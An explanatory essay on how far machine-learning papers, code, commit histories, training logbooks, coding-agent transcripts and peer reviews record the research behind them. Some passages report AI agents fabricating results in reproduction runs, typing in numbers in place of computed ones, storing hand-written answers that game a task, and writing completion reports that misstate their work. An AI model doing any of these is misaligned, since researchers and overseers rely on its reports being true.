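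A paper can be less complete than the program it describes. Papers often omit hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as how much the model changes at each step, and authors may not publish their code. *Position* (2026), which argues for making AI research easier to verify, describes unreleased code and data as the more prominent obstacle to reproducing results.

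### 255 papers without the authors' code

The computer scientist Edward Raff kept notes on the papers he tried to implement, many of them for a software library he was writing. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he analysed 255 of these attempts, on papers published between 1984 and 2017. He left out any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded. A paper counted as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75 per cent of its claims with his own code. He allowed some latitude on the numbers, so if a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster, 300 times was close enough. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent.

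Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were related to whether it could be rebuilt successfully. Papers that specified their hyperparameters or had more tables did better, and papers with many equations per page did worse. Pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-code form) helped if it was very detailed, but papers that gave only a terse list of steps did worse than papers with no pseudocode.

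The strongest predictor was readability, which Raff measured by how many times he had to read a paper to implement the whole method. He reproduced every paper he needed to read only once. The measure is partly circular, since a reader keeps going back to a paper that leaves something out. Neither the year of publication nor whether the authors had released their code made a significant difference.

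Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a conference's efforts to make papers easier to repeat, warns that authors may have been more willing to help if they knew their results would hold up. It also notes that large replication projects in other fields found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. Raff adds that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. But he rarely suspected that a result was false, and he remembers most failures as problems with the description, such as ambiguous notation, a missing step or an unstated setting, which an author could have cleared up in an email.

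Raff had no help from the authors for the other 205 papers, and he reproduced 139 of them, or 68 per cent. The papers' text was often enough for a skilled reader, although Raff could also use lecture notes for some well-known methods. He made all the attempts himself, and he never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, as much of today's machine learning does. Some of the failed attempts might also have succeeded with more time, since his longest successful one took four and a half years, on and off.

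### How PaperBench grades an attempt

Researchers now give the same kind of task to AI agents, language models that can run commands and write programs. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves, and could browse the web but not use the papers' original code or anyone else's replication. The OpenAI team then ran each agent's program on a clean machine to distinguish computed results from numbers the agent had typed in.

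For each paper, the team and one of the paper's authors wrote a tree of requirements. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's main contributions. It splits into smaller requirements, which split again until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these small requirements. Each concerns whether the code looks correct, whether it ran as required, or whether the results match the paper's.

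Each item passes or fails, and each higher-level score is a weighted average of the scores just below it. Suppose a tree has two branches with weights of 3 and 1. An agent that scores 50 per cent on the heavier branch and 100 per cent on the lighter one gets (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 62.5 per cent.

A language model grades the attempts because a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one. On attempts that people had also graded, the model's F1 score, which measures agreement with their judgments, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect grader.

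The best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 13.2 per cent. When Starace and colleagues stopped o1 from finishing early and told it to work in small steps, it scored 24.4 per cent, and 26.0 per cent in a longer, 36-hour run. They also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. o1 was ahead at first but improved little after the first hour.

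These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are little guide to the models of late 2026. Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026), a page on the company's website, presents a harder set of tasks based on the same idea.

The low scores are also only weak evidence that papers omit too much. Each agent received the paper along with clarifications from its authors that filled some of the gaps. The agents' logs show other problems. Most models stopped early because they concluded that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve, and none planned well for the time available.

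### Starting from the authors' code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results when they have the original code. It also examines a 2022 challenge in which researchers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. Of the 28 attempts for which all of the original code and data were available, ten succeeded only partially. Many of the programs contained errors or relied on outdated software.

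Starace and colleagues likewise found that authors' code was often incomplete or contained bugs, and they did not expect it to score perfectly on their benchmark. Published code preserves many settings that the paper omits, but these may therefore differ from the settings that produced the published results.

### What the papers specify

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used PaperBench's requirements to measure how fully papers describe the work needed to reproduce them. It compared 8,921 requirements from 23 papers with the papers' PDFs. The PDFs fully specified what was needed for 45.4 per cent of the requirements.

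| Type of requirement | Number | Fully specified | Partly specified | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3,942 | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Running the code | 4,355 | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Analysing the results | 624 | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

Papers more often mentioned a requirement but left out something needed to carry it out than omitted it altogether, which was rare. Missing hyperparameters made up 26.2 per cent of the gaps, vague descriptions 21.9 per cent, and cross-references given in place of details 13.4 per cent. Instructions for obtaining the data were the least complete, with full instructions for only 5.4 per cent of those requirements.

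The percentages are rough because a language model made these judgements. It had to cite a supporting passage for each one, and its confidence was high in about 64 per cent of cases. The set of papers also differs from the published benchmark, which has 20 papers and 8,316 requirements. Liu and colleagues say they used all 23 papers in the public release. Starace and colleagues mention two extra papers for development, which would account for only 22 of the 23.

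The standard is also strict, much like the one that none of the 193 cancer experiments met. A requirement may specify an exact setting when another would have worked just as well. Raff succeeded with two-thirds of the papers he tried without help, which suggests that a skilled reader can fill many such gaps, though those papers were older and mostly of a different kind.

### A replacement for the paper

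Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with an "Agent-Native Research Artifact", a folder of files that an AI agent can use directly. It contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code with its settings explained, and the raw results. It also contains a branching record of the research that includes, for every dead end, the original hypothesis, how it failed and what the researchers learned.

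Scientists have never had much reason to write such a record. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers who work with a coding agent now already produce most of it in their conversations with the agent. Their software extracts decisions and failures from these conversations at the end of each session. It also labels who suggested each idea, so that readers can tell a researcher's decision from an agent's suggestion. For older work, an agent compiles the folder from the paper, the code and any other available sources.

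To test the format, they asked agents 450 questions about the 23 papers and seven programming tasks. One group of agents had the new folders, and the other had a paper and its code where available, as is conventional. They then had agents reproduce results from 15 of the papers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Conventional materials | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on facts and methods | 80.8% | 95.6% |
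| Questions on settings and other details | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| Questions on failed approaches | 15.7% | 81.4% |
| All questions | 72.4% | 93.7% |
| Reproduction tasks, weighted by difficulty | 57.4% | 64.4% |

The new folders contained more information, so the gains do not show that the format itself helps. Liu and colleagues compiled the folders partly from PaperBench's requirements, which include many settings that papers omit, and then graded the reproductions against requirements from the same benchmark. The fairest comparison of formats uses questions that the published papers answer. On those questions, the new format raised accuracy only from 89.8 to 96.7 per cent.

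The reproduction result is also less clear than it appears from the headline figures. The plain average of the scores for the 15 papers is 61.6 per cent for the new format and 56.0 per cent for conventional materials, and the conventional materials did better on five of the papers. In three of the 30 runs, agents reported made-up results.

The conventional agents' score of 67.8 per cent on settings and other details is more revealing, because papers often omit these details, yet agents that could search the authors' code answered most of the questions about them.

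### Records of failure

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has published logs of thousands of agents' attempts at programming and research tasks, which made it possible to test whether a record of failures helps the next attempt. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 runs and found that 90.2 per cent of the money went on runs that did not reach the target score. A report on the winning run would leave out this unsuccessful work. The figure can't be applied to human research because agents work differently from people.

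For five open-ended machine-learning tasks, researchers gave one agent a paper-style account of a good solution and another agent the same solution with a record of what earlier agents had tried. They removed every earlier attempt that had beaten this solution, so neither agent could copy a better one. Each agent had eight hours and up to $50 of computing to improve on the solution.

The agent with the record made useful progress sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. In one task, the agents had to build a program that used an old, weak language model to solve 165 programming problems. According to the record, rewording the weak model's instructions would achieve little, and storing hand-written solutions looked more promising. The agent with the record settled on storing solutions within ten minutes, while the other agent spent more than six hours on the instructions before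 it arrived at the same approach. Storing solutions raised the score, though it arguably defeats the purpose of the task.

In another task, the agent without the record tried to unscramble part of a damaged model, saw the method fail after 19 minutes and abandoned it. More than five hours later it tried the method again, apparently having forgotten the first attempt. The agent with the record had read that the method did not work and never tried it.

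On the remaining two tasks, the record seems to have held the agent back. One was to speed up a calculation on 100 million numbers. The agent without the record noticed that the numbers were small enough to store more compactly, which greatly reduced the data it had to move. This idea was not in the record. The agent with the record briefly considered it but never tried it, and spent its time on the design recommended in the record.

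When Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the record did better on both. They conclude that a record helps most when it contains ideas the agent would not have found by itself. They suggest labelling each failure with the model that produced it, so that a stronger model can decide whether to try again. Records of human research would need similar labels, since an experiment that failed for a beginner may work for an expert.

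The evidence is thin because the detailed comparisons use only one run per agent, and other runs might have ended differently. The records also came from AI agents and covered many attempts at exactly the same task, which a human researcher's notes usually wouldn't.

### Recovering settings from other papers

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, most of the missing information had to come from outside the published paper and code. A program called PaperRepro instead looks for it in other people's work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, designed it around Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge but redefined each one by how a program could recover it:

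- Relational knowledge can be recovered from the code of papers that the target paper cites.
- Somatic knowledge appears only when the program runs, for example in an error message or an unexpectedly poor result. It has nothing to do with the body here.
- Collective knowledge consists of habits shared by many related programs, such as typical hyperparameters and training tricks.

PaperRepro first ranks the cited papers by how relevant their code is. It then sorts the parts of the new program into those it can copy, those it can adapt and those it must write from scratch. In one case, the target paper's method needed a network linking similar products. Two earlier papers had code for this, one that kept the network fixed and one that kept updating it. PaperRepro chose the fixed version, which matched the target paper's own code.

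After assembling a first version, PaperRepro runs it, compares the results with those in the paper and revises the code. Finally, it uses a list of common practices that it compiled by reproducing groups of related papers. It keeps a practice only if it recurs in about half or more of the papers in a group and improves reproductions of other papers.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and networks. They measured how far the performance of the rebuilt program, P′, was from that of the authors' program, P:

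gap = |P − P′| / max(P, P′)

If the authors' program scores 0.80 and the rebuilt one scores 0.72, the gap is 10 per cent. A rebuilt program that doesn't run has a gap of 100 per cent. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 per cent, compared with 34.72 per cent for the best competing system, which also used code from cited papers. Both ran on the same language model.

For the recommendation and time-series papers, more than 70 per cent of the code in the first version came from related papers, either copied or adapted. Removing parts of PaperRepro shows how much each one contributes:

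| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without the detailed comparison with related code | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without common practices | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without selecting relevant papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Without feedback from running the program | 49.55% | 52.33% |

Feedback mattered most, but part of its effect probably comes from getting broken programs to run. It also lets PaperRepro compare its results with the published ones and keep adjusting until they are close, so it could reach the right number with the wrong settings. Experts who read the code rated it 8.49 out of 10 on average for faithfulness and completeness, against 6.23 for the best competitor, so matching the numbers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

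### Details missing from one paper but present in others

PaperRepro's results suggest that details missing from one paper often appear elsewhere in the written record. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a similar approach, which links techniques in the background literature to code and gives both to an agent. Liu and colleagues credit work of this kind with gains of up to 10.9 per cent on PaperBench.

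Other papers can reduce the uncertainty about a missing detail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a paper omits a hyperparameter that has five plausible values. If a reader considers them equally likely, the uncertainty is log 5, or 1.61 nats. If 70 per cent of related programs use one value, 15 per cent use another, and 5 per cent use each of the other three, the uncertainty falls to 0.98 nats. Running the program with each value may remove the remaining uncertainty, if only one gives the published result.

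The common value would still be wrong for three papers in ten. It is most likely to be wrong where authors deliberately departed from common practice, and that departure may be the paper's main contribution. Other people's code is therefore a better source for routine details than for new ones.

A language model trained on public code and papers can learn such conventions in pretraining, without a system like PaperRepro to look them up. Its training data may even include the authors' own code for the paper it is rebuilding. Starace and colleagues treat this as contamination, because it could inflate scores on their benchmark. But if the question is whether the missing details are written down anywhere, that code counts as a written source for them.

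Much less help of this kind is available in biology. If no laboratory reports its stirring speed, reading a thousand papers will not reveal the usual one. A model could propose several speeds, but somebody would have to test them on real tissue.

Even in machine learning, rebuilding a paper is easier than producing a new one, because the agent can stop once it matches the published result. A researcher with a new idea has no such target and must decide whether a poor result comes from a wrong idea or a wrong setting. The finished code contains the settings the authors chose, but usually not the ones they rejected or the reasons for their choices, though the commit history may preserve some of this information.

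## Commit histories, project logs and open notebooks

Programmers usually save their work with Git, a tool that stores each change, or commit, with its date and a short message. Together, these commits form the project's commit history. If a researcher commits one version of a method and later replaces it, the finished code contains only the second version, but the history contains both. Many researchers share their code on the website GitHub, which can make the code's history public too.

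### Turning commits into decisions

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ResearchTrails, a dataset built from the code behind papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The dataset is meant to trace the course of each project, including decisions the researchers later dropped.

Commits do not correspond neatly to decisions. A researcher testing a new component may change its code, the training script and the plotting program in three separate commits, all for one decision. A single commit may also combine two decisions with some tidying. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore read each history in date order, along with the decisions it had already extracted. It labelled each commit as irrelevant, as support for an earlier decision, as a change to an earlier decision, or as the start of a new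 one. If the purpose of a commit was unclear, the model set it aside until later commits made it clear.

Language models sometimes invent details, so the model had to quote code for every decision. A program compared the quotations with the stored code, discarded any that did not match exactly, and rejected decisions left without a valid one. The model received only the title and abstract of the paper, which made it harder for the model to copy the paper's own account of the project. These checks show that a change happened, but not that the model interpreted it correctly. Gong and colleagues do not report asking the projects' authors whether they had made the extracted decisions.

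One of the histories comes from a project on steering trained image classifiers by adjusting a single number. On 6 September 2024 the researchers introduced a smooth replacement for a standard part of the network. They switched to a second version four days later and a third in November. In between, they trained classifiers on images with added noise, tried another kind of noise, and eventually abandoned noise training.

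### Why most papers have no usable history

| Stage | Papers, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS papers indexed | 15,234 |
| With a matching code repository | 5,037 |
| With enough commits before publication | 677 |
| With at least five extracted decisions | 599 |

About 4 per cent of the papers yielded a trajectory. Many had no link to a repository, the online folder that holds a project's code and history. Of those with a repository, more than half had fewer than five commits from before the paper appeared, and another quarter had a history of less than 30 days. The researchers probably worked in a private copy and uploaded the code once it was finished, so the fuller history may still exist as private text.

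### What researchers kept and dropped

The 599 histories contain 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project and a maximum of 205. About 51 per cent concern experiments, 39 per cent concern the method, and 9 per cent are ablations, which test how much a component or setting matters. Researchers retained 76.3 per cent of their decisions, replaced 12.1 per cent with a later one and abandoned 11.5 per cent without a clear successor. They replaced or abandoned an average of about five decisions per project.

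The true failure rate is probably higher than these figures suggest. The model was instructed to count a decision as retained unless the code showed that the researchers had dropped it, so a disappointing experiment counts as retained if its script is still there. Researchers may also undo a failed change before committing it. Suppose a researcher tries 100 changes, of which 40 work. She commits all 40, but only 12 of the 60 failures. The history then contains 52 changes, of which 77 per cent are retained, about the same share as in ResearchTrails.

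The trajectories also lack most results. Gong and colleagues removed computational notebook outputs, which change whenever somebody reruns the code, and kept only basic information about log files, such as name and size. They also told the model not to invent reasons. A trajectory can show that a researcher replaced one formula with another, but usually not which result prompted the change. Ideas that a group discussed and rejected before writing any code are missing.

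### Learning from histories and from final papers

Gong and colleagues tested whether a model can learn something from histories that it can't learn from papers. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the first one, two or three decisions of a project and asked it to predict the next. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared the prediction with what the researchers did. Ignoring exact settings, it gave up to two points for matching the part of the project they acted on and up to two for matching the kind of action, such as adding or replacing something.

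In some versions of the test, the predictor also received example histories or written guidance. Another model, Claude Opus 5, wrote this guidance based on either the histories of 19 projects or final papers. As a control, it also wrote guidance from the same histories with the decisions in random order. The table gives average scores out of 4 on 134 other projects.

| Help given to the predictor | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Average |
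|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Two random histories | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| The two most relevant histories | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Guidance from final papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Guidance from shuffled histories | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Guidance from histories in order | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

Guidance from the histories raised the average by 0.29. Guidance from final papers helped after one decision, but not after two or three, and made almost no difference overall. Shuffling the decisions removed nearly all the gain from the histories, so the order in which researchers worked seems to contain information that their papers lack. With Opus 5 as the judge instead, the average was still 0.26 higher with the histories than with the papers.

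However, the task gives histories an advantage, because any description of which step usually follows which will help to predict the next one. The guidance, which Gong and colleagues print in full, consists largely of such regularities. One is that a project with data but no way of scoring results will probably add one next. Another is that, when in doubt, the predictor should expect another change to whatever changed last. These rules describe how research code tends to grow, but they are little help in choosing a promising idea.

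The scores are also low. To check the judge, Gong and colleagues had a model write decisions that were related to the real ones but deliberately different. These scored 2.39 on average, while even the predictions made with the best guidance scored only 1.62.

A higher score wouldn't necessarily mean better judgement either. Predictions are scored against what the researchers did next, even if they later abandoned it, so a better but different idea earns few points. Somebody would have to carry out a predicted step to find out whether it was good.

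### Training a model on the histories

Gong and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 125 of the trajectories. Training it to predict the text of the next decision raised its similarity score from 1.03 to 1.20. The score peaked after the third of five passes through the data, although the model's loss on unseen projects kept falling. Reinforcement learning that rewarded similarity directly then raised the score to 1.51.

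The same judge supplied the rewards and the scores, so the model might have learned to suit that judge. But Opus 5, which had no part in the training, also scored the final model higher than the original (1.64 compared with 1.22).

A model can become better at predicting a record of research without becoming better at proposing what to do next, because the loss covers every token, including wording and exact settings, while the score covers only the kind of step. Gong and colleagues do not report a comparison model trained on final papers, so their training results do not show that histories are better training material than final papers.

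### Logbooks of large training runs

Some teams keep a fuller record in words. In 2022 Meta published the logbook from its training of OPT-175B, a language model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises about two months of that training. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. When the loss rose sharply instead of falling, the team went back to an earlier saved state and continued with smaller adjustments to the model. It also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and it switched back.

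Outside readers have found details in the logbook that the paper leaves out. The paper's account of its method states only that the model uses ReLU, a standard activation function. According to *lessons from opt logbook*, a set of online notes, the team could not get an alternative called swish to work well with the model's mixed-precision arithmetic. According to a calculation in another set of notes, *opt 175b*, the training job ran only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

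A logbook can include the observations behind each change, and these are mostly missing from ResearchTrails. But the OPT team had largely copied the design of an earlier model, GPT-3, so most of its difficulties were about keeping a very large program running and had less to do with choosing a question or recognising a good idea.

Few such logbooks are public. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of logbooks from large training runs, has entries only for 2021 to 2023, although its compiler asks readers to report any others. Besides OPT's logbook, it includes the records of BigScience, an open collaboration that trained the BLOOM model.

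### Experiments published as they happen

Marin, an open laboratory that trains language models, publishes its experiments while they are still running. Each experiment has an issue, a public discussion page on GitHub, and Marin intends the sequence of experiments to be a complete record of how it develops its models. If researchers open the issue before the run, it works somewhat like a preregistration. According to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the public material on one 32-billion-parameter model includes every experimental detour.

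Working in public also attracts advice. While that model was training, its loss jumped more often than a smaller model's had. According to Marin, some outsiders said the run was doomed, others hedged, and others thought the jumps were acceptable. Comments like these are useful for learning research judgement because people make them before they know the outcome, and a later reader can check who was right. Leading AI companies do not publish comparable records of their own training runs.

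Jean-Claude Bradley, a chemist at Drexel University, had started working in a similar way in 2005 with a project called UsefulChem, and he called the approach open notebook science. Information Today reports that he put every experiment from his laboratory, including the failures, on the web with its data. His group worked on antimalarial compounds and used a wiki as its notebook, Pichon writes in *Anything you'd like to share?*, a post on *Nature Chemistry*'s blog. Bradley later led open collections of solubility and melting-point data, according to his profile on figshare, a site for sharing research materials.

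Anyone could read Bradley's notebook while the work was going on, whereas historians have to wait for a scientist's notebooks to reach an archive. If Marta had kept an open notebook, her eleven sugar trials would have been public from the start, but it still wouldn't have recorded the wrist movement.

Few laboratories have followed Bradley's example. Pichon treated Bradley's work as the ultimate form of openness and asked other chemists whether they would consider blogging about their failed experiments. A laboratory that publishes all its results immediately gives competitors a chance to use them first.

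### Edits to manuscripts

Other records show how a paper was written. For *ScholaWrite* (2025), Le, Wang and colleagues built a browser extension that records each edit in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific manuscripts. They used it to record ten computer science graduate students' writing for four months. The dataset covers five papers and 61,504 edits, each labelled with one of 15 intentions, such as generating an idea or making a sentence clearer.

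The writers added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. More than half of their writing sessions involved at least three different intentions. Of the edits, 57.4 per cent produced new text and 11.5 per cent improved clarity. Another 7.0 per cent recorded initial ideas, often as notes that readers of the paper would never see.

Only 0.7 per cent of edits corrected scientific content. One writer changed a reported correlation from 0.78 to 0.68, but the record doesn't show how the writer found the mistake. Such edits may matter much more than their number suggests, since Lavoisier's drafts show that he sometimes changed his interpretation while writing.

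Annotators inferred the intentions afterwards, so these are less certain than the edits. In four of the five projects, the recordings cover only one of the three or four authors, so a supervisor's rewriting or objections may be missing. Overleaf and similar editors hold far more writing history, but most of it is private.

### Transcripts left by coding agents

Liu and colleagues based their Agent-Native Research Artifact on the record that researchers create when they work with a coding agent. A researcher asks for a change, the agent tries it, the computer returns an error or a result, and the researcher says what is wrong. Bradley had to decide to publish his failures, but researchers working with an agent record many of their own automatically.

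*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the logs that two popular agents, Claude Code and Codex, keep by default. Each log contains the user's messages, the agent's visible replies, the commands it ran and their output, with the time of every event. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 people, mostly from their own research work. To protect privacy, they removed the messages, commands and outputs before release, so the public version shows how long a command took to run but not what the researcher was trying to find out.

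Other collections keep the text of developers' sessions with coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed a tool that logs this work. About 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits, so the transcripts contain many attempts that a commit history would miss. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns, and these replies often explain why an attempt was not good enough.

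Transcripts can also become public when developers save them with their code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions found by searching GitHub for files exported by SpecStory, which saves conversations in the project folder. Most of this material concerns ordinary software development, so only some of it is useful for learning how research is done.

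These collections are also selective. *AgentLogs* (2026) warns that SWE-chat favours successful sessions, because developers have to install the tool and commit its records. AgentLogs instead collects logs from agents that run on GitHub's computers, and links each log to the change the agent proposed. Nearly all of its sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot.

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report, which can leave out as much as a scientific paper does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs in an earlier release of SWE-chat. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, though a good summary doesn't need to list every file an agent opened. Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more when the work had departed further from it, which is similar to post-hoc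 reconstruction in papers.

The one-in-eleven figure is approximate. A language model judged about half of the reports' claims against the log, and in a check of 99 of those claims, it agreed with human coding on only 55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion about how often the reports are false. The log is in any case the better source for training a model on the research process, because it lists the actions even when the report omits them.

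Most transcripts stay on the computers of the people who made them or of their employers. The company that runs the model also processes the messages and results, and its terms and the user's settings determine whether it may keep them or train on them. An AI company whose researchers use its own agents can collect transcripts from their daily work, while outside researchers depend on volunteers. Volunteers cannot provide a readable record of the model's internal reasoning, because the logs of Claude Code and Codex contain it only in encrypted form.

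## Public peer reviews as a record of judgement

Logs and commit histories show what researchers tried, but they rarely include an outside expert's opinion of the work. Journals and conferences collect such opinions before deciding whether to accept a paper. A reviewer lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses, gives reasons and usually recommends a decision. The authors reply, sometimes with new experiments, and the reviewer may then change the recommendation.

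A reviewer of Marta's paper might ask whether she thawed the heated and unheated tubes in the same way, then raise the score after she repeated the experiment with coded tubes. The finished article would include the new experiment but not the doubt that led to it. Unlike the comparison of dissertations with journal articles, published reviews can also show which changes to a paper came from the reviewers.

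But reviewers see only the manuscript. They can't ask Marta about eleven sugar trials she never mentioned, and they have no record of how she came to study frozen yeast or what she decided along the way. Reviewers of grant proposals do judge the choice of problem, but funders normally keep those reports confidential.

### Where reviews are public

The largest collections are in machine learning, where conferences publish full papers and matter as much as journals. Many of these conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview. One such conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, analysed 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The conference accepted 11,213 of these papers and rejected 17,426, and the authors withdrew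 the other 7,474.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that reviews at a similar conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), averaged roughly 3,500 characters in 2026. At that length, the ICLR reviews would contain about 75 million words, more than 150 times as many as Dunbar's recordings of laboratory meetings.

Most other collections leave out rejected papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree. *Nature Communications* began letting authors publish the reviews of their papers in 2016 and made publication compulsory in 2022, according to The Scientist's *Transparent Peer Review*. *Nature* began offering authors the choice in 2020. It now automatically publishes the reviewers' reports and the authors' responses for accepted papers submitted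 since June 2025, according to Springer Nature's *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025).

Two other publishers go further. The biology journal *eLife* publishes reviews with every paper that its editors send out for review, and since 2023 it has not accepted or rejected papers after review. *F1000Research*, which covers mostly medicine and biology, posts papers first and then adds signed reviews, including unfavourable ones. Each has published reviews of thousands of papers. Most journals in mathematics, economics and the humanities keep their reviews confidential, so these fields have almost no public record of reviewers' judgements.

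Even the ICLR record has gaps. Huang notes that OpenReview overwrites a reviewer's first score with the final one, so data collected later do not show who changed their mind. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that the public version of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the one revised after review. A search of the Internet Archive recovered the original versions of only 16 of these papers. Training data built from the public versions may therefore pair a complaint about a missing experiment with a paper that contains the experiment.

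### Sending the same paper to two committees

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

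| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both rejected, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The two 2021 committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers. They would have disagreed on 35 per cent if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, so their decisions reflected some shared judgement. But about half of the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers. Because the conference rejects most papers, a program that rejected everything would have matched a committee's decisions 77 per cent of the time, as often as the other committee did. A high rate of agreement with conference decisions is therefore poor evidence that a model can judge research.

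Beygelzimer and colleagues showed both sets of reviews to the senior reviewers who had handled the papers on which the two committees disagreed, and 48 per cent of the responses described a borderline paper with no real dispute. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof.

Huang estimates from ICLR's public scores that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers. This may be slightly too low. When Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement, but the true figure was 26.6 per cent.

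Cortes and Lawrence also separated each 2014 score into three parts: the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed strictness, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from individual opinion. They do not regard all of this as error, because reviewers can reasonably differ about what is new or important. A single score therefore gives a model only weak evidence about a paper, and several reviews are more useful.

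A reviewer's change of mind is also hard to interpret. Huang cites a study in which disagreement between ICLR reviewers fell by about 9 to 10 per cent after the authors replied, and another that found reviewers moving towards their colleagues' scores. The reviewers may have been persuaded by the authors or by each other. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the replies and 0.586 at the end. If the replies had helped reviewers see a paper's true quality, the committees should have agreed more afterwards, but the correlation barely rose. However, some authors put more effort into replying to the committee that already liked their paper.

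### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 submissions seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22, so scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

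They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best. This is plausible, but accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation with citations harder to see. Citations also reflect popularity, not just quality, and the scoring instructions did not ask reviewers to predict them. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about potential impact predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own assessments, at 0.25, perhaps because they feel surer about clearly written papers, which also attract more citations.

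### Writing like a reviewer

Developers often judge an AI reviewer by how closely its comments and scores match those of human reviewers. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Imitation* that this standard rewards replacing reviewers, when a system could help them more by finding errors.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) shows how far apart the two abilities can be. Fang and colleagues took a small open model and trained it to copy the steps of a much larger model as it read a paper, noted doubts and checked them against later sections. They then used reinforcement learning on ICLR papers. Part of the reward depended on how close the model's score s came to the human average h, on a scale from 1 to 10:

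reward = 1 − |s − h| / 9

Human review scores are easy for a model to approximate. In Alharbi's sample of ICLR papers, they averaged 3.4 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances. A model that gave every paper a 5 would score at least 0.8 on a paper with either average, without distinguishing good papers from bad.

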